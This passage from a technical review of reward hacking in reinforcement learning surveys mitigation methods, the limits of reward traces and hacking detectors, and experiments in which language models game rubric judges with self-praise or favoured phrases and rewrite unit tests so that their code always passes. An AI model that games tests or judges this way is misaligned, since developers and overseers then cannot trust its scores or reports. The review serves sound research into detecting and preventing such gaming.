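A policy can't calculate its occupancy measure as easily as its action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the difference with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. Their method, ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), alternates between two steps:

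1. Collect experience from the current policy and train the discriminator to tell it apart from the base policy's experience.
2. Lower the reward wherever the discriminator finds behaviour unusual for the base policy, then update the policy with PPO.

PPO itself stays the same. ORPO changes the objective, and the penalty keeps changing as the policy does.

The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. In the last task, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid, but standing in a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered.

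| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every learner ended up far below the base policy. The KL penalty on actions prevented most of the damage but added little improvement in the COVID task and none in the glucose task. The penalty on visited states and actions made up 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11% in the COVID task. (The tomato learner trained on the true reward did worse than the one with the penalty, so it can't have found the best policy.)

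Most of the benefit seems to come from measuring visits instead of actions. In the glucose task, a KL penalty on visited states and actions reached −48.9, almost the same as a $\chi^2$ penalty on both, while a $\chi^2$ penalty on actions alone reached only −74.8. Penalising visited states alone was less reliable, and with $\chi^2$ it barely improved on the base policy in the traffic task, at −2.18.

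These figures overstate how well all the penalties work, because each is the result with the best weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the weight this way. They also found that ORPO updated its discriminator too few times per round, so its policies still visited situations that the base policy never reached. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits.

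Liu and colleagues go further and train against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the notation above, the objective is

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}$$

In the toy race it gives 0.99 for always finishing and −1.00 for always circling, so it is less pessimistic about the intended behaviour than the earlier bound. Across five tasks, policies trained this way had the best worst-case reward, as expected, since they were trained on it. On the true reward, they are described only as competitive with ORPO. The method still needs a base policy and a value for $r$. Liu and colleagues chose $r$ by comparing worst-case rewards, with values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

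### Repairing the reward with human comparisons

Instead of penalising unfamiliar behaviour, a designer can ask people whether it is bad. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose preference-based reward repair (PBRR), which keeps the proxy and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which is just the proxy in the first round.
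2. Collect episodes from this policy and from a reference policy.
3. Ask a person which episode in each pair is better.
4. Fit $g$ to all the answers so far, then return to step 1 with the reward $r_{\text{proxy}} + g$.

The fit assumes that people prefer episode 1 to episode 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the total rewards and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the reference policy finishes a race for a total reward of 1 and the learner circles for a total of 1.2, the unrepaired reward implies that people would prefer the finish only 45% of the time. When people almost always prefer it, the fit has to make the reward for finishing much higher than the reward for circling, which it could do by raising the first or lowering the second.

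PBRR favours lowering the reward for circling. Its loss adds two terms to the usual one for fitting preferences:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{proxy right}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{proxy wrong}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over an episode $\tau$. The first added term discourages any correction where the proxy ranks the pair correctly. The second discourages changing the reward of the preferred episode where the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, because the reference policy may be poor. If it finishes the race slowly, raising its reward would also reward slow driving. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed both terms, the repaired reward favoured the reference policy's mistakes, and results were worse and less stable. Both weights shrink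 over the rounds, so the correction can eventually raise rewards too.

The experiments used the traffic, COVID, glucose and tomato tasks, with three seeds each. A program took the place of the human and compared episodes by their true reward, with some random errors. After two repairs, PBRR did better than every alternative except in traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in every task, and it beat its reference policy.

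One alternative was PPO with the best penalty from *Correlated Proxies*, which uses the reference policy but no comparisons. Another learned a correction from comparisons but did not compare the learner with the reference policy, and it often failed even with many preferences. PBRR still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was randomly initialised, so the comparisons seem to supply most of the useful information, as long as they contrast the current shortcut with some other behaviour.

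Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired rewards, using different seeds, and these also performed well. Longer training did not hurt performance in the traffic and COVID tasks, but it eventually made the policy worse in the glucose task, presumably because the repaired reward still had a flaw. The researchers track performance against the number of preferences collected, which doesn't show how many updates it takes to remove an old shortcut from a policy after a repair.

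### Checking experience before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduces MCVL, a method that tries to stop a shortcut before the learner reinforces it. MCVL wraps around an off-policy learner and controls what enters its replay buffer. Before storing new experience, it tests how training on it would change the learner.

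Before training, the method needs a *seed dataset* with no hacking in it. From this it learns a reward model $\hat R$, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function $\hat Q$, which predicts the return that follows. Each new step in the environment then goes through a check:

1. Compare the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, store the step and continue as usual.
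2. If they differ, make two copies of the learner. Train one with the new step and the other without it, for the same number of updates (5,000 in the standard grid settings).
3. Run both copies from the same starting situations and score them with the current reward model and value function, which stay frozen during the test.
4. Store the step if the copy trained with it scores at least as high. Otherwise discard the step and restart the episode.
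5. Train the real learner and the reward model on the replay buffer.

The score for an $n$-step run, with discount factor $\gamma$, is

$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_n,a_n)$$

For example, in Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm has to touch a target. The normal reward penalizes distance from the target and effort, so it never exceeds zero. Opryshko and colleagues added a hidden button that gives a reward of 50 once the arm's tip has stayed in a small region for 15 steps in a row. Random movements almost never do this, so the researchers used random experience as the seed dataset.

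Ordinary TD3, an off-policy method, first received the bonus when a target happened to lie inside the region, and then consistently learned to collect it. MCVL's reward model had not been trained on the bonus, so the reward of 50 triggered a check. The copy trained on the bonus went to the button instead of the target. The frozen reward model scored this as worse, so MCVL discarded the step.

Two running-robot tasks had similar flaws planted in their rewards. Ant, a four-legged robot, received a bonus of ten times its contact force when it ran fast and the force exceeded 400, so each bonus was over 4,000. HalfCheetah received a bonus for running fast with its front close to the ground. In all three tasks, MCVL's true performance was comparable to that of an *oracle*, the same base learner trained on the true reward. MCVL also matched the oracle in four grid tasks where DDQN, another off-policy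 method, learned to hack. These results cover ten seeds per task.

MCVL needed more help on the grid tasks than on the robot tasks. Random exploration finds the grids' shortcuts quickly, so the researchers collected the seed data in a version of each grid without the shortcut. In a tomato-watering grid, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. MCVL avoided the bucket only when the check used a model of the environment that tracked which tomatoes were really wet, and this model supplied much of the information the designer had left out of the reward.

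### How much the check contributes

Further tests help separate the effect of the check from that of the trusted data. In one grid, MCVL without any seed training hacked like the ordinary learner, but 300 steps of seed training on safe data were enough for all ten runs to avoid the shortcut. A simpler method, without the check, froze the reward model after the seed training and trained the learner on its predictions. This matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks, including all three robot tasks, so most of the seven did not need the check.

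The check mattered most in a grid called Absent Supervisor. A tile on the shortest path carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designer wants the agent to always avoid it. With the frozen reward model and no check, nine of the ten seeds did worse than the worst oracle seed, while MCVL stayed at the oracle's level. In one Ant run, the learner with the frozen model exploited errors in the model's predictions, so freezing a reward model can create a new proxy to hack.

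The forecasting step was also necessary. Opryshko and colleagues found that comparing the policy before and after each gradient update didn't reliably prevent hacking. One update hardly changes the policy, and by the time many updates have changed it, the reward model and the value function have also learned to score the shortcut highly.

MCVL guarantees that if the score is always within $\epsilon$ of the true return, storing a step makes the forecast policy at most $2\epsilon$ worse than leaving it out would. The guarantee covers a single decision, so small errors could still add up over many decisions.

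For MCVL to work, the shortcut must also receive a low score. Opryshko and colleagues give CoastRunners as a case where it might not. If the reward model has learned to reward collecting points, it will give a high score to a boat that collects them forever. MCVL works best against a reward source that was absent from the trusted data, and less well against an ordinary reward that the learner can collect in an unintended way. It also took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train on the robot tasks.

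### When a reference policy is too limited

Opryshko and colleagues also tested whether penalties on visited states could have worked in their grids. They took three policies for each seed: the *frozen* policy from the seed training, a policy that hacks and the oracle. They then looked for a penalty weight $\lambda$ that would rank the oracle first, with the frozen policy as the reference. If the hacking policy is further from the reference than the oracle is, the weight has to satisfy

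$$\frac{J_{\text{hack}} - J_{\text{oracle}}}{D_{\text{hack}} - D_{\text{oracle}}} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{J_{\text{oracle}} - J_{\text{frozen}}}{D_{\text{oracle}}}$$

where $J$ is the proxy reward and $D$ is the divergence from the frozen policy. A weight below this range allows the hack, and one above it keeps the learner at the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy drifts in almost every episode, and finishes and circles in one episode in a thousand each. Always finishing and always circling are then equally far from the reference policy, so no penalty weight can favour finishing if circling earns more reward. The penalty can help only if the reference policy does the intended behaviour more often than the shortcut.

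In Rocks and Diamonds, no seed had a suitable weight. In the other grids, the share of seeds with a suitable weight was 0% to 60% for Box Moving, 0% to 30% for tomato watering and 40% to 100% for Absent Supervisor, depending on the type of divergence and how the researchers made the policies random. The tomato watering result differs from the good one in *Correlated Proxies*, but the two studies used different reference policies and standards of success. Laidlaw and colleagues asked whether a policy improved on its base policy, while Opryshko and colleagues asked whether the objective could select the oracle. MCVL also had a model of which tomatoes were really wet, and the penalty did not.

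### What each method uses besides the proxy

All of these methods use information that the proxy reward doesn't contain:

| Method | Learner | Extra information | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | PPO | Base policy; true reward to choose the weight | Hacked every task |
| Worst-case training | PPO | Base policy; assumed correlation | Not tested |
| PBRR | PPO | Comparisons of episodes; reference policy | Starts from a proxy that leads to hacking |
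| MCVL | DDQN or TD3 | Hack-free data; sometimes a model of the true state | Hacked like the base learner |

No method here, using only the proxy reward, reliably avoids a shortcut that earns more of it. The small networks in the traffic task did avoid one, but their size could equally have prevented them from learning something useful.

Some information beyond the reward is unavoidable because, as with the relabelled bandit, a method that uses only the reward trains the same policy whichever behaviour the designer wanted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* raises a similar problem with the bucket: how could an agent know that it isn't an ingenious way to water all the tomatoes at once? Skalse and colleagues found that almost any imperfect proxy is hackable, which suggests that writing the proxy more carefully won't usually remove the need for this information.

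The forms of information differ in how hard they are to obtain. A base policy is easy to obtain if people already do the task, as with driving, but it limits how far the learner can improve. Comparisons can correct flaws the designer didn't foresee, but only if people can recognise the hack. People would have missed the hack in which a robot claw only appeared to grasp an object. Hack-free data is easy to collect when random behaviour rarely finds the shortcut, but many of the shortcuts in the case reports were easier to find than the intended behaviour.

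### On-policy and off-policy learners on the same flaw

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) directly compared A2C, an on-policy method, with Rainbow, an off-policy one, on the same small grids, and both learned to exploit the flaws in the rewards. The studies above mostly use one kind of learner for each task, so they can't show whether on-policy learning makes hacking worse.

The theory predicts this for a shortcut such as the bucket. Standing in it earns the highest possible proxy reward, so either kind of learner should settle there if it optimises well. Consistent with this, PPO hacked a version of the tomato task in *Correlated Proxies*, and DDQN hacked another in the MCVL experiments. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, also covers both kinds of learner, but mainly to test detectors, which are discussed under reward traces.

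One of the grids is a simplified CoastRunners, in which a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. Moving back and forth on one arrow earns as much as sailing round the track, so neither kind of learner has a reason to prefer the full lap. In the original game, the boat scored more by circling than by finishing the race.

The type of learner can matter when the shortcut earns less reward. In another grid, the agent can collect gold worth 50, which ends the episode, and drink whisky worth 5 on the way. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it then moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. An off-policy method such as Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy the agent could follow, which is to drink the whisky and then walk straight to the gold for a total of up to 55, even though the agent's random moves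 prevent this. Sarsa, an on-policy method, learns from what the agent actually does after drinking, so it learns to walk around the whisky.

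## What reward traces show and hide

The experimenters above could count hacks because they had kept a separate true reward. Most designers have little more than the reward trace, which records how much reward the learner received but not how it got it. If a shortcut and a real skill yield the same rewards throughout training, their traces are identical, and no analysis of the traces alone can distinguish them. In the relabelled bandit, for example, a run that learns to circle and a run that learns to finish, each for a reward of 1, have the same trace, so a detector that uses only traces must flag both or neither.

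Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write this limit as an equation. They study language models that earn a score from a second language model, the judge, and they split the score $J$ into

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality of the answer, $B$ is extra credit that comes from the judge's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The trace contains only $J$. Suppose a bias adds 0.5 to any answer with a favoured phrase in it. The average score rises by 0.2 if the answers get better by 0.2, but also if the phrase spreads to another 40% of them. The StarCraft II team was in this position when it saw the reward rising as expected and had not yet looked at what the units were doing.

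Reward traces are more useful for spotting an inferior shortcut, because a run stuck on it earns visibly less than one that escapes. When the shortcut earns more reward than the intended behavior, keeping the best of several runs makes the designer more likely to end up with a run that uses it. If each of ten runs has a 10% chance of finding the shortcut, there is a 65% chance that at least one finds it and that the designer keeps such a run.

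Shortcuts are much easier to detect when we know the maximum reward the intended behaviour could yield. In the Reacher task with the hidden button, the normal reward never exceeds zero, so a single positive reward reveals the shortcut. The CoastRunners boat also scored more than it could have by finishing the race normally. But this check misses shortcuts that yield the same reward as the intended behaviour or less, and for most robot tasks nobody knows the maximum.

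### Warning signs and their innocent causes

A learner's reward may jump when it finds a shortcut, and the on-policy loop makes a jump likely. In the two-action race, the expected plain gradient changes the policy slowly while circling is rare and fastest once both actions are common. With a step size of 1 and circling worth 0.2 more than finishing, a policy that starts out circling in one episode in a thousand needs about 5,060 updates before it circles half the time. Going from 10% to 90% takes only about 130 updates. The average reward therefore stays near 1 for thousands of updates, then quickly rises most of the way to 1.2.

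An intended skill that the learner discovers late produces the same burst. Changing the task midway can also make the reward jump. (The phase transitions that Pan and colleagues found were jumps between network sizes, which need not show up as a jump within any one run.)

The spread of returns between episodes also changes. In the same example, the standard deviation peaks at 0.1 when the policy circles half the time and falls to 0.02 when it circles 99% of the time. A boat repeating one loop earns almost the same return every episode, but so does a boat that has mastered the course. Fading out an entropy bonus also makes returns more uniform.

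Episode length is sometimes more specific. A boat that circles never crosses the finish line, so all its episodes run to the time limit. If every step reduces reward and failing carries only a small penalty, a learner may instead find a quick way to fail, which shortens its episodes. But episodes also get longer when a walking robot stops falling over, and shorter when a racer gets faster. The rule for ending an episode also affects its length. When Batra's team removed the height cutoff for its humanoid, a robot that fell over would have had longer episodes whether or not it then learned to slide on its hips.

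Most robot rewards are sums of several terms, and one term may rise while the others stall. The brick-stacking arm could earn reward for reaching the brick before it had lifted or stacked anything. Early in training, the logs look the same whether the arm is learning normally or is stuck collecting the reaching reward. They differ only later, when the lifting and stacking terms would rise in a normal run but stay flat in a stuck one.

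### A humanoid whose logs looked better than its behaviour

Bora's humanoid study, discussed earlier for its impossible leg lift, describes several cases in which the logs looked healthy while the robot did something wrong. It follows one PPO policy for a simulated 1.91 m robot over 13,500 iterations, in stages that added skills such as faster walking. Because the study has one author and covers one training lineage, it can show that these failures happen but not how often.

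In the clearest case, the reward originally penalized turning the waist, a term copied from a robot that turns with its hips instead. Bora removed the penalty for training on rough terrain, and the waist then sat at its 45-degree limit at every step. The twisted policy had better logs than the corrected one, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%.

The two reward totals can't be compared reliably because the correction changed the reward function, so they apparently include different terms. The fall rates don't depend on the reward function. If both policies faced the same terrain and pushes, twisting made the robot more stable and probably earned more reward.

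When the reward has no term for the waist, even a tiny side benefit from turning pushes the joint to its limit. Suppose each radian of turn adds $g$ to the reward. With a penalty of $\mu q^2$ on the angle $q$, the best angle becomes $g/(2\mu)$. If $g$ is 0.1 and $\mu$ is 0.5, that is 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. In the final version, the robot receives a target angle for the waist and earns reward for matching it. A plot of the waist angle would have shown the problem immediately, because the angle had zero variance.

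A reward term can also hide a fault in the quantity it is meant to control. The robot crept forward when commanded to stand still. The term for following the speed command was $\exp(-v^2/\sigma^2)$, where $v$ is the speed error and $\sigma$ was 0.5. At a drift of 0.2 metres per second, this term is still at 85% of its maximum, which would look like good tracking in a log. Adding a penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

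The leg-lift task produced two more misleading logs. The first came from a *curriculum gate*, a check that the learner has to pass before the task gets harder. To pass, the learner had to keep its tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, below 0.25 radians. The lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees, or about 1.03 radians. A miss of that size on one joint for 30% of the motion adds only about 0.03 to the average, and the logged error was 0.06 to 0.07. If the other nine joints were perfect, the hip could have missed by up to 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, for the same share of the motion and still passed.

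The gate never blocked an increase in difficulty. The difficulty rose seven times, at about the fastest rate the schedule allowed, while the robot kept both feet on the ground. On a plot, this rise would look like steady progress. An excellent learner could also pass every check, so a perfect pass record doesn't prove that a gate is too lax. But a gate that has never blocked an increase has provided no evidence of skill, and Bora recommends treating such a curriculum as unvalidated.

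The other misleading log measured the height of the lifted foot. During training it read 61% to 69% of the target, but with the exploration noise switched off, the policy never lifted the foot. The noise moved the ankle's target angle by about 40 degrees, compared with 6 degrees at the hips. This tipped the foot onto its toe and raised its centre of mass while the foot still carried about 360 newtons, more than half of the robot's weight. More episodes would only have given a more precise estimate of the noise's effect. The corrected measure counts height only when the force on the foot is below 1 newton.

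These logs help explain how someone could try seven fixes on an impossible motion. Each fix changed the reward term it targeted, and that change is easy to mistake for progress if nobody replays the policy without noise.

A curriculum reset can also cause sudden changes in a trace. In the study, saved policies didn't include the state of the curriculum, so at one stage boundary the speed curriculum fell from 1.7 to 1.0 metres per second and the terrain level dropped from 5.6 to 3.5. The easier tasks could change the logged results even though the policy was the same just before and just after the boundary.

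### Detectors tested in 15 environments

Combining several signs might work better than relying on a single ambiguous one. Shihab's *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* tested six detectors on 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. Each detector targets one category of hacking, such as gaming the specification or tampering with the reward. The detectors examine rewards and actions at several time scales and track whether the proxy and true rewards stay correlated. An episode counts as a hack if enough detectors flag it.

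Experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and judged 21.3% of those to be hacks. The combined detectors had a *precision* of 78.4% (the share of alarms that were correct) and a *recall* of 81.7% (the share of hacks they caught). If these rates held across all the labelled episodes, the detectors would have caught about 375 of the 459 hacks and raised about 103 false alarms.

The detectors wrongly flag about 6% of honest episodes, which becomes a problem when hacking is rare. If 1% of episodes were hacks and the error rates stayed the same, only about 12% of alarms would be correct.

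The other 13,091 episodes add little evidence because no expert labelled them. Each counted as a hack if at least three of the six detectors agreed. Shihab acknowledges that this is circular and reports accuracy only for the labelled set. The method also requires a well-defined true objective, so the results don't show what a designer could learn from a proxy trace alone. Removing either the specification-gaming or the proxy-optimisation detector lowered the F-1 score from 0.80 to 0.76, while removing any of the other four changed it by about 0.01 or less.

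Hacking usually appeared between episodes 200 and 800. It emerged gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%. An alarm that responds only to sudden jumps would miss most cases.

In the labelled set, A3C, an on-policy method that collects experience with several copies of the learner at once, hacked in 26.4% of episodes, compared with 17.8% for SAC, an off-policy method. Shihab attributes this difference to A3C's aggressive exploration and SAC's conservative updates, but the tasks could also explain it. Hacking was much more common in Atari games (28.7%) than in MuJoCo robot simulations (16.2%), and standard SAC works only with continuous actions like those in MuJoCo. A fair comparison would run both algorithms on the same tasks, with the same amount of training and similar levels of skill. PPO had more intermittent hacking than average, at 14%. Shihab suggests that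 PPO's clip may cause this, but did not test this by varying the clip.

A separate experiment of 600 runs varied the reward function instead of the learner. Of the three properties it tested, the match between the proxy and the true objective had the largest effect. A close match lowered the hacking rate by 31%, and frequent rewards lowered it by 19%.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents one framework for both reinforcement learning and language models. The paper first appeared in July 2025, and a revision in January 2026 gave it its current title and central claim. An *evaluator stress test* changes things that shouldn't affect the score, such as an answer's formatting or a bug in the simulated physics, and checks how much the score depends on them. The test runs the evaluator again on altered inputs, so it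 provides information that a reward trace doesn't contain.

For reinforcement learning, however, the revised paper reports the same precision (78.4%) and recall (81.7%) as before, on the same number of labelled episodes. It also repeats the earlier result that countermeasures reduced hacking by 54.6%. A different method would be very unlikely to match the old precision and recall to a tenth of a percentage point, so either the stress test is largely a new description of the six detectors, or the old figures don't measure it. The revision does put more emphasis on the expert-labelled episodes and adds a test on 1,200 labelled language-model outputs, with 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall. It also reports that some warning signs appeared before quality declined.

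### Finding when hacking starts

An experimenter needs to know when the hacking began to test whether a detector fires at the right time. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a training environment with a deliberate flaw. One judge scores each answer against a list of criteria, and a second judge adds 0.5 if the answer has a certain feature. The feature is a set of favoured words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed format. The learner, a small language model trained with GRPO, receives only the total score, but the researchers can see both parts.

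They planted each of the four features in two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Hacking developed in six of the eight runs, where the total reward kept rising while the clean part levelled off or fell. In the other two, the learner didn't exploit the bonus during training, probably because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

Wang and colleagues defined the start of hacking as the first step at which the bonus raised the average score by at least a set amount and the feature appeared in at least a set share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of these thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The table compares this step with estimates from a detection agent, described below. The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the feature in good answers with the odds of finding it in poor ones during the first 60 steps.

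| Run | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Instructions, words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Health, words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Health, closing phrase | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |

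Within each task, the learner exploited a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it, probably because the on-policy loop reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, including parts that did nothing to make it good. The early phase of such a hack is also hard to see in a reward trace, because real improvement and the shortcut raise the score together.

In the health task, a larger bonus sped up the discovery of favoured words, which reached 20% of answers at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, step 93 with 0.5, and step 80 with 1.0. The size of the bonus made almost no difference for the fixed format, which reached 20% between steps 169 and 171 each time. The small model had trouble producing this format even when asked for it directly, succeeding in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. How fast a shortcut spreads thus depends on both the reward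 gap and the learner's ability to carry it out.

The detection agent is a language model that can search the training log and run calculations on it. The log includes prompts, answers and total scores, but not how the score splits into its clean and biased parts. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut might be, counts how often it appears at different steps, and narrows down where the count starts to rise. The better of two versions missed the reference step by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format run, where the shortcut emerged gradually.

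Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler monitor, which judged a few answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing the steps. It missed three of the six runs. When they added the scores, it missed the same three, and its total error on the rest rose from 217 to 300 steps. Its estimates varied widely between repeats, so the increase may be chance, but there is no sign that the scores helped. The agent did better by tracking how the answers changed.

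The agent can identify when a hack started without understanding what the hack is. One version dated the start of the self-praise in the health task to within one step, but described it as a format template. A general-purpose coding agent dated the hack in the same run 302 steps too early because it mistook longer answers for the hack.

All six test runs contained hacking, so they can't be used to measure the agent's false-alarm rate. An agent that searches a long log for suspicious changes will usually find some, because ordinary training changes a model's style too. The two runs in which hacking never developed would have been a useful control, but the test didn't include them.

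### Measurements that add information

A designer can learn more by scoring the policy on a task that training doesn't use. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, CHERRL's original model scored 31.7. Training with the clean judge raised this to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7, even though the training reward had risen. This check works only if the test doesn't share the training reward's flaw. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge also gives higher scores to some of the patterns that the training reward favored.

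A separate test can also mislead if its procedure is faulty. Bora tested whether the humanoid could withstand pushes by resetting many simulated copies at once and pushing them all after the same delay, so they were all at the same point in their stride. 88% fell after a push of 0.5 metres per second from one side, but 50% fell after a push of 2.0 metres per second. Adding more copies would not have fixed this. With random timing, the share of walking robots that fell, pooled over four directions, rose steadily from 3% for the weakest push to 47% for the strongest.

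Replaying the policy without exploration noise takes almost no compute. If success drops sharply, as it did for the raised foot, the noise was producing much of the result. If it doesn't drop, the designer still has to check that the success measure captures the intended behavior, because the policy itself can produce unwanted behavior, as it did with the twisted waist.

Separate logs for each reward term show where the reward comes from, but they leave out anything the designer forgot to reward. It helps to log physical quantities too, such as joint angles and contact forces, and to record the largest error as well as the average. When the reward function changes, the designer should also score old and new policies under the same version. Otherwise, the designer can't tell how much of the gap between 27.4 and 25.7 came from the humanoid's behaviour.

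Watching the behaviour catches some shortcuts that nobody thought to measure, but it fails when the camera hides the trick, as it did with the claw. The choice of episodes also matters. In one exploratory test, an agent compared only the first and last checkpoints of a CHERRL run and dated the hacking to step 631, although it had started around step 116. Wang and colleagues recommend counting a suspected shortcut at widely spaced checkpoints, then looking more closely at the period when it becomes common.

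In the repaired toy race, the trace drops from 1.2 to 0.7 immediately, before the policy has changed. If it later climbs to 1, the boat could be finishing the race, or it could have found another shortcut worth 1. The same count of circling and finishing episodes at each checkpoint would distinguish the two, and would show how many updates the recovery took.

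## Experiments with language models

Developers now train language models with the same on-policy loop used for robots and game-playing agents. The reward often comes from an automatic checker, such as a set of unit tests for code. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such a checker gives the same score to a properly derived answer and to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning.

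With language models, researchers can also plant a known loophole, use a program to recognise the answers that exploit it, and compare several remedies on the same task. Such experiments are rare with robots and games.

### GRPO and its zero-advantage case

Most of these studies use GRPO, the method from the noisy-checker experiment, which takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. If answer $i$ earns $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the advantage is

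$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Suppose one answer in a group of eight hacks the checker and earns a reward of 1, while the other seven fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the hack gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. If seven of the eight hack the checker instead, each hack gets about 0.38, and the one answer that still tries to solve the problem but fails gets about −2.65.

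Once all eight hack, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Programs usually add a tiny number to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose the designer repairs the checker so that hacks receive a reward of 0. If all eight answers are still hacks, the mean reward is also 0, so the advantages remain zero. Penalizing each hack by 10 points makes no difference, because the mean falls to −10 as well. The repaired reward therefore doesn't push the policy away from the shortcut. In the repaired toy race, the outdated baseline discouraged circling for a while, but GRPO recalculates its baseline from each new group, so it doesn't have even this temporary effect.

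To recover, the learner has to sample a different answer that gets a higher reward. If the policy writes such an answer once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain one. That answer gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the repair left a reward gap of 0.01 or 10, because dividing by $s$ cancels the size of the gap. A larger penalty therefore doesn't speed up recovery. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark described below, mentions that developers sometimes remove groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect before the update, which would discard the stuck groups.

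A KL penalty towards a fixed reference can still move the policy because it doesn't depend on the reward, and so can updates on other prompts because they change the same network. None of the experiments below measures whether a policy recovers this way, since they apply their remedies from the start of training instead of repairing the reward after the policy has settled on a hack.

### How test rewriting takes over

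Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. An answer earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. An answer could also exploit a loophole by redefining the function that runs the tests, which the prompt never asked the models to do.

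Both models went through three phases, in all five random seeds:

1. In roughly the first 10 updates, many answers rewrote the tests, but the models wrote new tests that their own code then failed.
2. Until about update 25, rewriting became less common and the models mostly tried to solve the problems.
3. Rewriting then returned in a form that only printed results and could never fail, and it soon dominated.

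In the first two phases, an on-policy learner dropped a shortcut without help. The early rewrites earned little reward, and the policy was still sampling alternatives. The later rewrites earned 3.5, the same as a correct solution, but were far easier to produce. When trained without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of the LeetCode test problems. At that rate, an honest attempt that always compiles earns about 0.96 on average, so the hack earns several times as much as an honest attempt.

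Two further experiments support this explanation. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to rewriting, but Llama, which solved fewer, did return to it. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and hacking took over sooner when the limit was lower.

### Lowering the reward of suspicious answers

Wu and Tang then proposed *Advantage Modification*, which looks for signs of a shortcut in the model's internal activations:

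1. Write pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the speaker takes a shortcut. One pair is about closing support tickets without fixing the problem, or fixing it properly.
2. Average the difference in activations between the two sentences over 60 pairs. The result is a "shortcut direction".
3. During training, score each answer by how far its activations point in that direction.
4. Convert the score to $z$, the number of standard deviations above the group's mean.
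5. If $z$ is positive, lower the answer's reward, then calculate GRPO's advantages as usual.

They tested two ways to lower the reward, with strength $\alpha$ and the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$r' = r - \alpha z \qquad\text{or}\qquad r' = r\,[1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)]$$

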